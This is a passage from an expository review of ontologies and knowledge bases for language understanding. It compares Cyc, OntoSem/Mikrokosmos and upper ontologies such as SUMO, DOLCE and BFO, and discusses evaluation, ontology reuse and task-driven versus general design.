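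As something like a test, Lenat and colleagues' original 1984 plan was to encode 400 sample articles from a one-volume desk encyclopedia, along with everything a reader would already have to know to understand them. Davis asks whether this is still a goal and how close Cycorp has come, and notes that very few examples of Cyc's reasoning have been published. Most of those combine the hierarchy with selectional constraints, which frame systems also handle well. But Davis also points out that customers had kept paying for thirty years and must have been reasonably satisfied, although it is hard to know what that means without knowing how they use Cyc.

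Davis describes researchers outside Cycorp as mostly turning to Wikipedia, WordNet and almost anything other than Cyc. An important exception is the group at Northwestern University that built NextKB on OpenCyc's ontology. The group uses it in CogSketch, a program for understanding sketches, and offers it as an open resource. This shows at least that Cyc's concepts can be useful without Cycorp's inference engine.

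NextKB keeps Cyc's microtheories, which Forbus says can help with language. When someone playing a strategy game mentions an "explorer", they more likely mean a unit in the game than a Ford Explorer, and a program that reasons within a microtheory for the game never has to consider the car. The program can also create a temporary microtheory as a scratchpad and add background knowledge only as a problem requires it. Like a frame, a microtheory provides a limited body of relevant facts, but it is organized around a situation instead of a concept. Forbus describes the design without testing it, so the description is not evidence that NextKB interprets language more accurately than a rival knowledge base would.

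### Scoring a representation of meaning

Nirenburg's group had a clearer task from the beginning, but it is still hard to judge whether a text meaning representation is right. For the sentence about Roche, a system might correctly choose ACQUIRE but make Docteur Andreu the buyer. A single mark for the whole sentence would not show that the system got the event right and the buyer wrong.

The group therefore scored parts of the representation separately. Nirenburg, Beale and McShane (2008) entered OntoSem in a shared task, where different teams analyse the same texts. They prepared correct text meaning representations, then scored OntoSem on choosing word senses and finding semantic dependencies, the links that show who did what to whom.

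In an earlier evaluation, *Evaluating the Performance of the OntoSem Semantic Analyzer*, Nirenburg, Beale and McShane (2004) set out to judge the quality of the representations and identify the cause of each class of error, so that the group would know whether to work on the knowledge or the programs. A single accuracy figure for Cyc or OntoSem can't make that distinction. A year later, McShane and colleagues wrote that their disambiguation results had been "quite good", but granted that the program didn't always succeed.

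In *Word Sense Disambiguation* (1997), Mahesh, Nirenburg and colleagues on the Mikrokosmos team objected that existing approaches to the same problem needed large amounts of training text or relied on rigid selectional constraints, and that researchers had demonstrated them only on a small scale and mostly in isolation. The group has continued to object to methods demonstrated in isolation, but much of its own later work has also been demonstrated only on a small scale.

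McShane (2017), in *Natural Language Understanding (NLU, not NLP) in Cognitive Systems*, states that the group had specified more abilities than it had implemented, and implemented more than it had formally evaluated. It had run formal evaluations of four:

- choosing word senses
- interpreting expressions of several words, such as "take pity on"
- working out what difficult referring expressions refer to
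- detecting and filling in missing verb phrases, as in "I couldn't open it but she could"

OntoSem's programs for noun compounds and sentence fragments had not been formally evaluated. A newer version of OntoSem, which interprets a sentence word by word, had not yet been evaluated.

McShane and Nirenburg devote a chapter of their 2021 book to measuring progress. Reuver's 2022 review of the book, *Cognitive Science; Computational Linguistics*, counts six evaluations of particular linguistic abilities and two of the whole system. In the tests of particular abilities, the developers emphasised detailed linguistic analysis of errors afterwards and did not use a test set on which several human annotators had closely agreed. In the whole-system tests, they ran English sentences through every stage except reasoning about the situation, judged the results qualitatively, and found "quite a number"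 of the meaning representations correct. Reuver objects that tests like these make the system hard to compare with similar ones.

The group rejects the usual tests. McShane argues that competitions in language processing pick out one phenomenon, such as pronouns, and annotate only some of its easier cases. She also argues that they favour systems that don't need to understand anything. A search program can find when Detroit was founded if just one document among thousands states it plainly, but an agent in a conversation hears each remark once, with whatever hesitations and half-finished phrases it contains. McShane adds that people praise a robot for doing well in one setting but criticise a language system for the same thing.

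These are reasonable objections to some tests, but they don't rule out a test in which a group takes unseen sentences from its own chosen domain and has independent people judge the interpretations. Such a test would suit an agent built for one kind of work and still produce a number that others could use.

McShane's examples show what the ontology is supposed to contribute. In one, a boy's father talks at length with the surgeon "and then he proceeded to operate". Grammar favours the father as the referent of "he", since he is the subject of the first clause, but the frame for SURGERY favours the surgeon, and the agent has to give the frame more weight. The agent already has both pieces of evidence, but weighing them against each other is what McShane calls a major challenge. Her group hopes that expectations from the agent's current task will settle many such conflicts.

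The frames can also make up for a missing word. A program that reads "The jiffers took a bath" and has never seen "jiffers" can look up the usual agent of BATHE and conclude that jiffers are probably people, or at least animals. In Cox's study, the missing verb "fame" was enough to stop work on a sentence about a man "famed as" Dr. Death. The difference is mostly in how the language program uses its knowledge. Cyc also records what kind of thing can fill each role, so a program built on Cyc could make the same guess.

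The group's ontology also has gaps. McShane acknowledges that it covers neither hot pink cars nor dogs without tails, because it describes how the world typically is. An agent that has to learn about particular things must therefore learn a lot from the text. McShane says that the agent's most ambitious method, learning new words by reading many examples of them, did not yet give high-quality results.

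Like Cycorp, the group has put its system to use. Its simulated patients for training doctors could learn new words and concepts and interpret some indirect and incomplete remarks. Java, Finin and Nirenburg, in *Text understanding agents and the Semantic Web*, adapted OntoSem to process Web documents and publish their meaning in OWL, a standard language for ontologies. They also worked on importing Web facts that OntoSem needed. In both directions, the main problem was translating between OWL and OntoSem's notation. These projects show that the frames can support working software, but they don't measure how much the frames contributed.

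### Can the two be compared?

None of these tests compares the two knowledge bases on the same material. Mahesh, Nirenburg, Cowie and Farwell assessed Cyc for language processing in 1996, but they were building a rival ontology at the time, so their assessment was not neutral.

Choosing word senses is the only task that both groups have scored, but comparing TextLearner's 57% with a figure for OntoSem would mean little. The score depends on how many senses the lexicon lists for each word, so a system whose lexicon lists only one sense of "pitcher" cannot choose the wrong one from its list. TextLearner's figure also leaves out words for which Cyc lacked the right concept, so it would not be comparable with a score that included them.

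Davis doesn't think a contest would be useful, because no other system competes with Cyc in a meaningful sense. But one test Davis suggests for Cyc would also work for Nirenburg's ontology. The knowledge base would have to rule out impossible interpretations from another program, such as absurd translations or pronouns matched to the wrong person. Both knowledge bases could receive the same candidate interpretations, already parsed and with the words linked to concepts, which would remove most of the lexical failures that dominated Cox's study. The score would depend on how many bad interpretations each one rejected, how many good ones it rejected by mistake, and how long it took.

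## How much do the top levels of an ontology matter?

Most of the failures in Cox's test came from missing words and unconnected everyday relations, far below the top of Cyc's hierarchy. Designers of upper ontologies have still argued at length about the top levels. One of the most heated arguments is about how things persist through time, and a patient who has surgery is a good test case.

### The patient before and after surgery

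Suppose Mary Smith, the patient in the earlier example, has her appendix removed on Tuesday. She has an appendix on Monday but not on Wednesday. If a program stores both facts without dates, it contradicts itself:

```
(hasPart MarySmith Appendix1)
(not (hasPart MarySmith Appendix1))
```

On one view, called endurantism or the 3D view, a person is wholly present at each moment of her life. There is one Mary Smith, and all of her is there on Monday and again on Wednesday. Only the facts about her change, so each fact that can change needs a time:

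```
(hasPart MarySmith Appendix1 Monday)
(not (hasPart MarySmith Appendix1 Wednesday))
```

On the rival view, perdurantism or the 4D view, a person extends through time as well as space, much as an operation does. The first incision is a part of the operation, and in the same way Mary-on-Monday is a part of Mary. The facts need no times because they concern different parts of her:

```
(temporalPart MaryMonday MarySmith)
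(temporalPart MaryWednesday MarySmith)
(hasPart MaryMonday Appendix1)
(not (hasPart MaryWednesday Appendix1))
```

(Strictly, the appendix has temporal parts too, and MaryMonday contains only one of them.) Semy and colleagues describe the same choice for a soldier who loses an arm.

Both versions give the same answer about whether Mary had an appendix on Monday, but they need different bookkeeping. The 3D version adds an argument to every relation that can change, and the binary slots in Nirenburg's frames cannot hold it. The 4D version keeps relations binary but adds individuals. A program that counts a surgeon's patients must not count MaryMonday and MaryWednesday as two people. To find Mary's blood group on Wednesday, a program needs a rule that blood group carries over from the whole person to her temporal parts, whereas weight does not.

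McShane and colleagues mostly avoid the problem by attaching the time to the event. In their representation of the sentence about Dr. Jones, SURGERY-1 has a time and Mary Smith doesn't. A scriptlet could then compare the patient before and after, as the ACCELERATE scriptlet compares an object's velocities.

Their ontology puts objects and events in separate branches, which is close to the 3D view, and this separation helps a program interpret language. In "The reception lasted two hours", "reception" could mean a party or a hotel desk. If only events can last, the program can rule out the desk. That constraint would not work in a strict 4D ontology, where the desk also extends through time. But a practical 4D ontology would still need to distinguish parties from desks, and the constraint could be stated in terms of that distinction, so the program would reach the same interpretation.

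Designers also disagree about whether two things can be in the same place at the same time. Some treat a vase and the clay it is made of as two objects, and likewise a person and her body. In a surgical example from Semy and colleagues, someone who gets a new heart is still the same person on this view, but someone who gets a new brain is not. If a patient dies on the operating table, the person ceases to exist and the body remains. Others allow only one object in each place, so when the patient dies, a single object stops being alive. Designers also differ on whether an ontology should follow the way people think and talk or the way science describes the world. Semy and colleagues observe that these choices tend to go together, since someone who wants to follow science usually also wants as few kinds of object as possible.

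### SUMO, DOLCE and BFO

Three well-known upper ontologies show how designers have settled these questions. *Towards a Standard Upper Ontology* describes how Niles and Pease created SUMO by merging freely available ontologies, then proposed it to a working group of the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, as the starting point for a public standard. In July 2001, SUMO had 654 terms and 2,351 assertions.

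The merger forced them to settle questions that the original designers had answered differently. They removed a category, derived from the philosopher Charles Peirce, for anything that brings two other things into a relationship, because it was hard to justify to engineers. After much debate on the project's mailing list, they chose the 3D view and made objects and processes disjoint, because they wanted to include existing theories of processes and of parts and wholes, and the latter assumed a substantial notion of object. They also considered keeping incompatible theories as separate packages under a common top, so that a user could choose a consistent set.

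Niles and Pease describe such clashes between theories as their major problem, but classifying processes, one level further down, was also hard. They found little to guide them, so they adapted a classification of more than 3,000 English verbs. A language program needs this part of an ontology to distinguish operating on someone from treating or examining them.

DOLCE, the Descriptive Ontology for Linguistic and Cognitive Engineering, came out of a European research project that ran from 2002 to 2004. Its designers, led by Nicola Guarino, wanted to capture the categories behind natural language and common sense. They meant it as the first module in a library of upper ontologies, against which others could compare their assumptions. BFO, the Basic Formal Ontology, grew out of work by Barry Smith and Pierre Grenon. It has two parts, one for an inventory of everything that exists at a given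 moment and the other for processes that unfold over time. Mary Smith would appear in each inventory during her life, and her operation would appear among the processes.

The sizes in this table come from Mascardi, Cordì and Rosso (2006), in *A Comparison of Upper Ontologies*:

| Ontology | Made for | Size in 2006 | Objects and processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUMO | A free general standard for data exchange, search, reasoning and language processing | About 1,000 terms and 4,000 axioms | Disjoint categories |
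| DOLCE | Making explicit the categories behind language and common sense | About 100 terms and a similar number of axioms | Separate categories |
| BFO | A common basis for ontologies of particular parts of reality, with early uses in biomedicine | 36 classes | Separate modules |

With its mid-level and domain ontologies, SUMO had grown to about 20,000 terms and 60,000 axioms.

All three therefore separate the patient from the operation, despite their different philosophies. Semy and colleagues found a similar overlap among upper ontologies when they looked at a military system that tracks tanks. Its builders considered giving each tank a series of time-stamped snapshots, but settled on property values that change whenever a sensor reports something new. Semy and colleagues thought this favoured a 4D ontology. But SUMO, Cyc and DOLCE can all represent things that unfold in time, so the team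 doubted that this requirement could help anyone choose among them.

Their evaluation scored the ontologies on licensing, modularity and maturity, and discussed the philosophical choices separately. They leaned towards DOLCE but thought the best approach might depend on the situation, and they hoped to run a formal experiment if they had the resources. Mascardi and colleagues compared seven upper ontologies using the published literature and the developers' comments, without trying the ontologies out. One of their stated reasons for using software-engineering criteria was that these are "not (easily) scientifically falsifiable". Neither comparison can show whether a program would do better with one top level than another. To test that, someone would have to change only the top level, keeping the lower concepts, the lexicon and the reasoning program fixed, and run the same sentences or questions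 through each version.

### Where the work happens

Cycorp's experience is less direct evidence but covers many projects. Reed and Lenat report that most of the minute-by-minute work of linking another ontology to Cyc happens at the middle and lower levels, which contain the subject's vocabulary. When projects request changes, Cycorp revises the lower levels most often, the middle levels less often and the upper levels least. One rare upper-level addition was the concept of an abstract container, which can contain intangible things. Cycorp needed it to represent software diagrams, in which a package contains other components.

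Cycorp's staff linked Cyc to 3,418 codes for countries and their subdivisions, to WordNet through over 12,000 Cyc terms, and to more than 10,000 categories from the Open Directory, a catalogue of websites. They eventually removed the Open Directory links, which had become too much work to maintain because the directory's editors kept reorganising the categories without preserving their identifiers. Agreement about objects and processes would not have prevented this problem.

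Reed and Lenat caution that the work happens lower down because Cyc already has a large middle level, and that anyone with only an upper ontology would have to attach everything at the top. They don't report how many hours the work took at each level.

Mikrokosmos also grew mostly at its lower levels, but partly because of how its builders worked. In the procedure Mahesh describes, a builder adding a concept starts at the top and repeatedly moves to the child that covers the intended meaning. When no child covers it, the builder adds the new concept under the current one. This procedure makes the lower levels grow even if the top is badly designed, so the growth is weak evidence that the top was right.

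The amount of work done at a level is also a poor measure of how much the level matters. Cycorp may rarely touch the assertion that living things and artifacts are disjoint, but Cyc's proof that no person is a country depends on it. The fish dish with an age in years inherited its age slot because the slot was defined too high in the Mikrokosmos hierarchy. These examples show that the top levels need to be correct and consistent, but not that a 3D top is better than a 4D one.

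### What engineers reused

The best figures on reuse come from a programme run in the late 1990s by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Mostek and colleagues tested their program for comparing conflicts as part of it. *The DARPA High-Performance Knowledge Bases Project* (Cohen, Schrag and colleagues, 1998) describes the programme's overall goal as letting engineers select and extend components from a library of reusable ontologies. *Does Prior Knowledge Facilitate the Development of Knowledge-Based Systems?* (Cohen, Chaudhri and colleagues, 1999) studied the programme's first year and found that some kinds of prior knowledge help more than others.

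If a task needs *n* terms and an existing ontology already contains *k* of them, the reuse rate is *k*/*n*. In *Ontology Construction Tool Kit*, Chaudhri, Lowrance and colleagues (2000) applied this ratio to the knowledge base that their team built over two years at SRI, a research institute in California. The team started with an upper ontology of about 3,000 general terms, mainly from Cyc, and had to answer questions about international crises that it had not seen in advance.

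One question was whether Iran had launched ballistic missiles in wartime since the Shah's rule. The upper ontology had no concept for ballistic missiles, so the team added one under the existing concept for weapons. The team represented the launch as an attack, which they placed under an existing concept for hostile acts. The upper ontology already had relations for who performs an action, what device they use and which of two times is later.

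The team could only estimate reuse by kind of knowledge, because it hadn't organised its knowledge base that way:

| Kind of knowledge | What the upper ontology already contained |
|---|---|
| Time | Everything the team needed, a reuse rate of 100% |
| Paths, such as a pipeline between two places | Everything the team needed |
| Space | Many relations, such as bordering, but not "eastern" or "western" |
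| Actions and interests | Many of the necessary concepts, but not all |

The upper ontology supplied 16% of the terms in the finished knowledge base. The rate was 29% for terms in rules and 12% for terms in individual facts, which mention more specific things. The team's own knowledge base already contained 62% of the terms just before the final evaluation, but this comparison favours the team's work because it covered the same subject and already included whatever the team had borrowed.

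So an upper ontology can save engineers from reinventing general vocabulary, especially terms for time. Semy and colleagues would expect this, because people who specialise in general concepts have usually thought harder about them than someone building a weapons ontology. But the ratio doesn't measure how much time the engineers saved. The team also used only one upper ontology, so we can't tell from its figures whether another would have worked as well.

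How the team used the ontology says more about the philosophical choices. In the first year it took only the names of the terms it wanted and their descriptions in English. In the second year it used a procedure called slicing:

1. Choose the terms that the application needs.
2. Add the concepts that limit what can fill those terms' arguments.
3. Add the concepts above all of these in the hierarchy, with any facts attached to them.
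4. Repeat until there is nothing left to add.

The last slice had 2,544 of the upper ontology's 16,434 axioms. *Using Prior Knowledge* (Chaudhri, Stickel and colleagues, 2000) also describes a stricter version that skips concepts with no useful facts attached. In Cyc's chain from persons to living things, for example, a program could link primates directly to mammals if nobody needed a fact about placental mammals. The SRI team concluded that engineers can reuse an ontology without agreeing with everything in it, and that trying to agree on the whole upper ontology would have wasted effort.

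Reuse also took work, because the engineers first had to understand what they were borrowing. They relied on a graphical browser and extensive documentation to do so. Aitken (1998), who extended the same upper ontology to describe sources of information, thought that documenting the reasons for its design was the key to reusing it, and that the ontology would benefit from reorganisation. *An Experiment in Ontology Reuse* likewise found that engineers need significant effort to apply an existing ontology. The SRI team admitted that engineers tend to prefer their own representations, often without any benefit to the system.

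### Sharing a top level

The main argument for a standard upper ontology is that it lets separately built systems exchange data. Niles and Pease want the owners of existing databases to map their data to a common ontology just once. Linking each pair of ten ontologies directly takes 45 mappings, but linking each to a common ontology takes only ten. A shared top level can also catch mistakes, as when Cyc's constraints stopped "Algerian" from being classified as a place.

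Two systems can agree about the top levels of an ontology and still disagree about the concepts they need to exchange. Two groups on the DARPA project both had to represent one party supporting another's action, such as a terrorist attack. They could create a concept for acts of support and make each case an instance of it, or they could give actions a slot called "supports". The groups held a meeting and chose the slot. An upper ontology that contains both actions and slots allows either choice, so sharing one would not have settled the question.

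Semy and colleagues quote Robert Colomb, who doubts that universal ontologies can connect information systems at all, because these systems mostly record institutional facts, which vary enormously with context. For example, two hospitals might both classify a patient as a person, but one might count everybody on its register as a patient and the other only those in its beds. Sharing an ontology can be difficult even within one subject. *Practical Experiences in Trading Off Ontology Usability and Reusability* describes a common ontology for several programs that plan air campaigns, and reports that it was difficult to make an ontology suit one use well and also suit several.

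A single language agent has much less need for a standard top level. Its lexicons all refer to the same ontology, so a Spanish entry and an English one already share their top categories. The agent needs those categories to be consistent and to separate things that its lexicon and reasoning treat differently, such as parties and desks. Its understanding of a sentence doesn't depend on whether those categories match DOLCE's.

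The agent needs to share concepts when it takes in outside knowledge or works with other systems, and most of those concepts will be well below the top of the ontology. If McShane and colleagues import a tree of surgical procedures, they can attach it at SURGERY. An agent that schedules operations has to agree with the hospital's records about what counts as a patient and when an operation starts. If the hospital stored each patient as a series of dated snapshots, someone would have to write one rule to combine each patient's snapshots into a single person.

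## Should the task decide what goes into an ontology?

A program that schedules operations needs to include how long an appendectomy takes and which staff have to be there. A program that translates news articles needs neither fact, but it does need to include the fact that surgeons operate on patients, or it may translate "operation" as if it meant a military campaign. Someone building an ontology for one of these programs could leave out whatever that program doesn't use. This saves a great deal of work, and Nirenburg's group has built its ontology roughly this way since the 1990s. But the ontology may be little help with the next program, and Lenat started Cyc largely to avoid that problem.

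### Only the distinctions that the programs need

Hovy and Nirenburg (1992), in *Approximating an Interlingua in a Principled Way*, turned the idea into a rule while working on the machine translation project PANGLOSS. They argued that an ontology for translation should be "just sufficiently powerful" to represent the distinctions that programs need to analyse the source languages and generate the target languages in the chosen domains. They thought most builders had relied on introspection, so the resulting ontologies reflected personal quirks more than any application's needs.

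Their method covers one language at a time. For English, the builder starts with distinctions in the grammar. English speakers count chairs but not sand, so the ontology has separate concepts for countable and uncountable objects. They also use "have" for an arm, a spouse and a car, so one concept covers possession in general. The builder then places the objects and actions of the domain, such as banking, under these general concepts.

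To add a second language, the builder draws up the same kind of hierarchy for it and merges it into the existing one from the top down. A new entry may match an existing concept or subdivide one. For example, English probably needs only two levels of formality, and Japanese would add a more elaborate system beneath them. Sometimes two languages divide things in ways that cut across each other. If one separates countable things from uncountable ones, and the other separates tall, thin things from the rest, the builder can create a concept for each of the four combinations.

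The builder can also use the rule to decide what to leave out. Arabic and Hebrew have a special form for exactly two of something. If the ontology required that distinction, a program analysing English would have to find out whether "the doctors" meant two doctors or more than two. The text might not show this, and the answer would be useless for translating into French. Hovy and Nirenburg would let the builder omit the distinction and leave the Arabic and Hebrew generators to work it out or guess.

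They admit that the resulting ontology may not suit legal reasoning or everyday reasoning about physical objects. They don't regard this as a problem, since they only wanted it for translation.

### Situated development

By 1996, Nirenburg's group had a fuller method. Mahesh sets it against five other ways of choosing concepts and finds something wrong with each:

| What drives the choice | Mahesh's objection |
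|---|---|
| An encyclopedia, as in Cyc | Encoding all human knowledge is largely intractable, and most projects can't afford to try |
| A domain | The domain's peculiarities become part of the ontology, which may then be useless elsewhere |
| A single task, such as merging databases | The ontology may contain only what that task needed and not cover even its own domain |
| The lexicon of a language | The ontology picks up the nuances of that language, and adding a concept for every word sense is the easy way out |
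| A formal theory | The ontology may never grow large enough to serve any domain or task |

Mahesh rejects both building an ontology for a single task and building an encyclopedia. In the group's method, situated development, people add knowledge only when a working system needs it, and they test it in that system immediately. The "situation" is the whole project, including the people writing lexicons for several languages, the programs and the testers.

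An addition to Mikrokosmos typically went like this:

1. A lexicographer working on a Spanish word couldn't find a concept for one of its meanings, and sent a request. (The browsing tool had a button labelled "Onto-Complain" for this.)
2. An ontology developer pointed to an existing concept, added detail to one, created a new one, or suggested another way to write the lexicon entry.
3. The team ran the semantic analyser with the new concept almost immediately.
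4. If something was wrong, the developer heard about it within a few days.

At most two people were developing the ontology, and more than ten were browsing it, so someone was likely to notice a mistake.

Guidelines kept the developers from adding too much. They were not to create a concept if an existing one was close or only slightly more general, and not to create "walk-to-airport-terminal" as a kind of walking. They were to break an event such as BUY into its stages only if a text required it. Mikrokosmos had concepts for force and acceleration but not Newton's second law, which connects them, because Mahesh couldn't imagine the law being useful enough in translation to be worth including.

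### How much to say about swimming

Mahesh's worked example is the pair of English verbs "swim" and "float". The developer has to decide whether they need one concept or two.

Comparing languages doesn't settle whether swimming and floating are one concept or two. Spanish, like English, has a separate verb for each, *nadar* and *flotar*. Russian has *plyt* and *plavat*, and each can mean either swimming or floating. A developer who looked only at English would probably create two concepts, while one who looked only at Russian might create one.

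The developer next looks for a dimension along which the meanings differ. Swimmers move themselves, whereas something that floats is passive, a difference Mahesh calls agentivity. Thinking about this dimension brings to mind related meanings, such as "dive" and "sink", which the developer can add at the same time although nobody has asked for them.

The developer could also distinguish things in water by their density relative to the water, whether they move horizontally or vertically, and whether they go up or down. With all these dimensions, the ontology could represent walking on water and floating beneath the surface. The developer could even work out that a passive object denser than the liquid can't rise, but by then they would be rederiving known physics.

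Mahesh's team kept only the difference in agentivity. They made SWIM and FLOAT separate concepts under HORIZONTAL-LIQUID-CONTACT-MOTION and recorded nothing about density. They had done the longer analysis only because the organisers of a 1995 workshop asked for it. Stopping at agentivity was clearly right for articles about company mergers, but a program that answered questions about shipwrecks would also need density.

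### Does the method deliver what it promises?

Mahesh proposes measuring success by dividing the number of concepts that programs use in processing texts by the number that people have added. As a simpler check, the team looked for parts of the hierarchy that no lexicon entry referred to, and found no such part more than two levels deep. This shows that the concepts were connected to words, but the team had not yet done the finer analysis needed to show that they helped a program interpret a text.

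Situated development also involves more guessing about future needs than its definition suggests. If lexicographers had asked for several types of furniture, for example, a developer might add others, and lexicographers often requested those concepts later. Requests tapered off sooner than the team expected.

A second demand, for uniform coverage, takes the method further from strict need. Mahesh's *Developing Ontological Foundations for Interlingua*, a short position statement, argues that if some concepts have a default value for an attribute, every concept that could have that attribute should have one too, or the knowledge will be useless in processing. The missing link for OVEN, for example, made a program choose the wrong appliance. A developer who adds only what today's texts require will create such gaps, and can avoid them only by adding facts that nobody has needed yet.

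Nirenburg's group kept to its approach as ready-made resources such as WordNet became popular. In *The Rationale for Building an Ontology Expressly for NLP*, Nirenburg, McShane and Beale (2004) complained that researchers in natural language processing (NLP) were spending their time finding ways to use resources that didn't suit them. They thought it better to acquire the right knowledge from the outset, since researchers would probably have to do so eventually.

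A year later, McShane and colleagues supported this with figures from an attempt to merge the top levels of Mikrokosmos with SENSUS, an ontology that others had made by rearranging and extending WordNet. A program suggested 883 matches, of which 244 were correct, 256 nearly correct and 383 wrong. They also argued that a bigger resource can be worse. WordNet lists "beloved person" as a meaning of "heart", so a program that uses it finds ambiguity in sentences that would otherwise be clear.

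The merging figures show that programs of the late 1990s were bad at aligning ontologies. They are weaker evidence that a language system needs its own ontology, because a person could have checked 883 suggestions by hand. McShane and colleagues, however, expected that nobody would ever correct a resource as large as SENSUS. They still wanted to import outside ontologies for specialised fields such as medicine, and they used WordNet as raw material for their own entries.

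### The interaction problem

Researchers on expert systems, programs that imitate a specialist's reasoning, had already given a general reason to expect that knowledge depends on its use. In 1988, Bylander and Chandrasekaran called this dependence the interaction problem, writing that the way someone represents knowledge to solve a problem is "strongly affected by the nature of the problem and the inference strategy".

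The task affects which facts are worth writing down. Mikrokosmos could do without the fact that runners sometimes have both feet off the ground, but a program that judged race-walking would need it more than any other fact.

The inference strategy matters too. A program that reasoned by deduction wouldn't need the extra links Mikrokosmos used to search for short paths. Mahesh thinks the type of reasoning determines an ontology's content more than the overall task does. On this view, missing facts are a bigger obstacle to sharing ontologies than different notations, because a program can translate between notations but can't supply facts that nobody entered.

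Cyc separates what it stores from how it reasons, so its builders don't have to know the inference strategy in advance. This solves only half of the interaction problem, because they still have to decide which facts to write.

In the mid-1990s, Gruninger and Fox, at the University of Toronto, proposed a procedure for designing an ontology around its use. The designer first lists the questions a program must be able to answer using the ontology, which they call competency questions. For a hospital's schedule, these might include "Which operating rooms are free on Thursday?" and "Can Dr. Jones take part in two operations at once?" The designer then adds the terms needed to state the questions and the axioms needed to answer them, and checks that the answers follow from the axioms.

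This gives a clear test of whether an ontology is finished, which Mikrokosmos and Cyc both lack. It works best when the designer can foresee the questions, but nobody can list everything a patient might say to a doctor. The closest thing Mahesh's team had to such a list was a collection of 400 news articles about mergers and acquisitions. The team paused adding concepts once the ontology covered almost all the Spanish words in those articles.

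### Brittleness

Lenat's case for a general knowledge base starts from the problem that programs fail in situations their builders didn't foresee. In a 1985 article, Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd call such programs brittle. Expert systems of the time performed impressively within their specialities but failed outside them, usually without detecting that they had reached their limits.

According to the article, people cope better because they can fall back on more general knowledge when their specialised knowledge runs out. This includes encyclopedic facts and common sense, such as that an object can't be in two places at once. They can also draw analogies from anything else they know, however remote from the problem. A doctor who is stuck might compare treating a disease to fighting a war, and think of containing the infection.

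The argument from analogy is the hardest for a task-driven builder to accommodate. Nobody building a medical ontology would include military tactics on the grounds that doctors need them. If such remote knowledge is useful as a source of analogies, analyzing the task cannot identify it in advance, and the only safe policy is to include a lot of everything.

Lenat also expected breadth to make further growth easier. A builder entering a new rule could find a similar one, copy it and edit it, and a larger knowledge base would be more likely to have a close match. Cyc could do some of the editing itself. Suppose it contained the fact that medicine resembles warfare and a rule about sending infiltrators to undermine the enemy. It could detect that medicine had no such rule and suggest one with bacteria in place of enemy soldiers.

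Cyc's applications offer some support for the first part of the argument, since the general rule about removed parts helped the Cleveland Clinic's program interpret a query about appendectomies. There is much less evidence for the claims about analogy and growth. The breakthrough in learning that Lenat predicted never came, and the analogy in the 1985 article only illustrates what Cyc was meant to do.

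In 1996 Mahesh replied that nobody had shown Cyc to be useful, or even necessary, for analysing text, and that anyone using it for translation would still have to add all the inference rules translation requires. This is a fair objection to the idea that general knowledge removes the need for specialised work. Lenat made the more modest claim that a program falls back on general knowledge when its specialised knowledge fails.

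The two projects disagreed about what justifies a separate concept. In a footnote, the 1985 article proposes that a concept deserves its own entry only if there is something special to say about its members. This rules out a concept for one-legged programmers who love sushi, unless they have something else in common. WALK and RUN in Mikrokosmos would also fail this test. They are separate concepts because different words refer to them, which is a good enough reason for translation but gives a reasoning program nothing to draw inferences from.

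### Guarino's defence of reuse

Guarino's *Understanding, building and using ontologies* (1997) responds to the interaction problem by defending the independence of knowledge about a domain from knowledge about how to solve problems in it. The article is a commentary on work by van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga, who, as Guarino reads them, had taken the interaction problem for granted.

Guarino argues that builders can make knowledge reusable across tasks and should systematically try to, even when they are working on only one. Guarino doesn't claim that an ontology can be free of any point of view, and grants that an engineer, a physicist and a chemist may describe the same phenomenon differently. Guarino would like builders to draw on a general library, with some ontologies for domains and others for tasks and methods, and to specialise what it holds for each application. Guarino thinks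 most methods concentrate on analysing the task and so neglect analysis of the domain.

In the hospital, a domain ontology would describe operations, surgeons and operating rooms. A task ontology for scheduling would describe activities, resources and time slots, and could equally be used to schedule trains. The application ontology would connect them by treating an operation as an activity and a surgeon as a resource. The domain ontology would not classify surgeons as resources, because they are resources only from the scheduler's point of view.

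Van Heijst, Schreiber and Wielinga (1997) replied in *Roles are not classes*. One point in dispute was whether the interaction problem exists at the "knowledge level", that is, in what a system knows, regardless of the notation used to record it.

The examples from Mikrokosmos suggest that the task does decide what goes into an ontology, but that some of its effects are more serious than others. A task often leads builders to leave out facts, such as the one about runners' feet, that anyone could add later without disturbing the rest. Decisions about structure are harder to reverse. Leaving scriptlets out of Mikrokosmos saved work on the translation project, but the group had to change the ontology's format when the agents it built later needed them.

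Nirenburg's group acknowledges that the loss of reuse is a drawback. *Formal Ontology and the Needs of Ontological Semantics*, a chapter of Nirenburg and Raskin's 2004 book, explains that a designer who keeps to one domain can describe it more accurately, but that the description becomes less portable as it becomes more specific. The chapter calls Guarino's plea for reuse reasonable. The drawback is serious because writing an ontology by hand takes years, and it would matter less if AI agents could write a new one for each task.

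Mahesh's position statement reports striking similarities in how Cyc, Mikrokosmos, WordNet and SENSUS organise and classify concepts. Mahesh even thought it possible to agree on a common ontology for translation. If purpose shaped ontologies very strongly, those built for different purposes should look quite different, so the similarities give Guarino some support. However, SENSUS came from WordNet, so the four are not independent. Hovy and Nirenburg found little disagreement among the upper parts of three other ontologies, but all three were for language processing, so their agreement is less surprising.

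### Letting language decide

In *The Theoretical Status of Ontologies in Natural Language Processing*, Bateman (1992) agrees with those who favour task-driven design that builders must settle an ontology's purpose before they can organise it. Bateman worked on the Upper Model, a hierarchy of concepts for Penman, a program that generated text. People expected ontologies to organise knowledge of the world, represent the meanings of sentences and serve as an intermediate language for translation, and Bateman saw no reason to assume that one organisation would suit all these uses.

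An ontology designed around one program's inferences rarely suits another program. Cyc was meant to be general, but Bateman thought its purpose was too vague to guide its design. Its builders classified things by the inferences those things allowed, without making clear which inferences mattered. Bateman found the reusable part of Cyc's ontology at that time "not very deep" and somewhat tangled.

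Bateman's solution is to choose a task that is very general but precise enough to constrain the design. Expressing knowledge in language is such a task, because people can put almost any knowledge into words. A designer can use the detailed behaviour of a language as evidence. For example, a program must talk differently about things that English speakers count and things they don't, so that distinction belongs in the ontology.

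Bateman prefers this to looser appeals to language, such as one by Nirenburg and Levin. Russian has no exact equivalent of "afford", and a Russian speaker might say something closer to "I can't allow myself this". Nirenburg and Levin still wanted an ontology to have a concept for affording, because its meaning seemed basic.

Part of Bateman's evidence is JANUS, a language system whose builders moved its ontology away from linguistic categories to make it more general. A later attempt to derive a broad taxonomy for JANUS from a dictionary went badly. Bateman thinks the change was probably one reason, though this is hard to know without a comparison.

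Language seems to constrain the general levels of an ontology better than the specific ones. English grammar treats scalpels and teaspoons alike, so a designer can't learn from it which of them surgeons use. A designer who relies on language also risks mistaking its features for features of the world, a danger Bateman acknowledges by quoting the linguist Ewald Lang.

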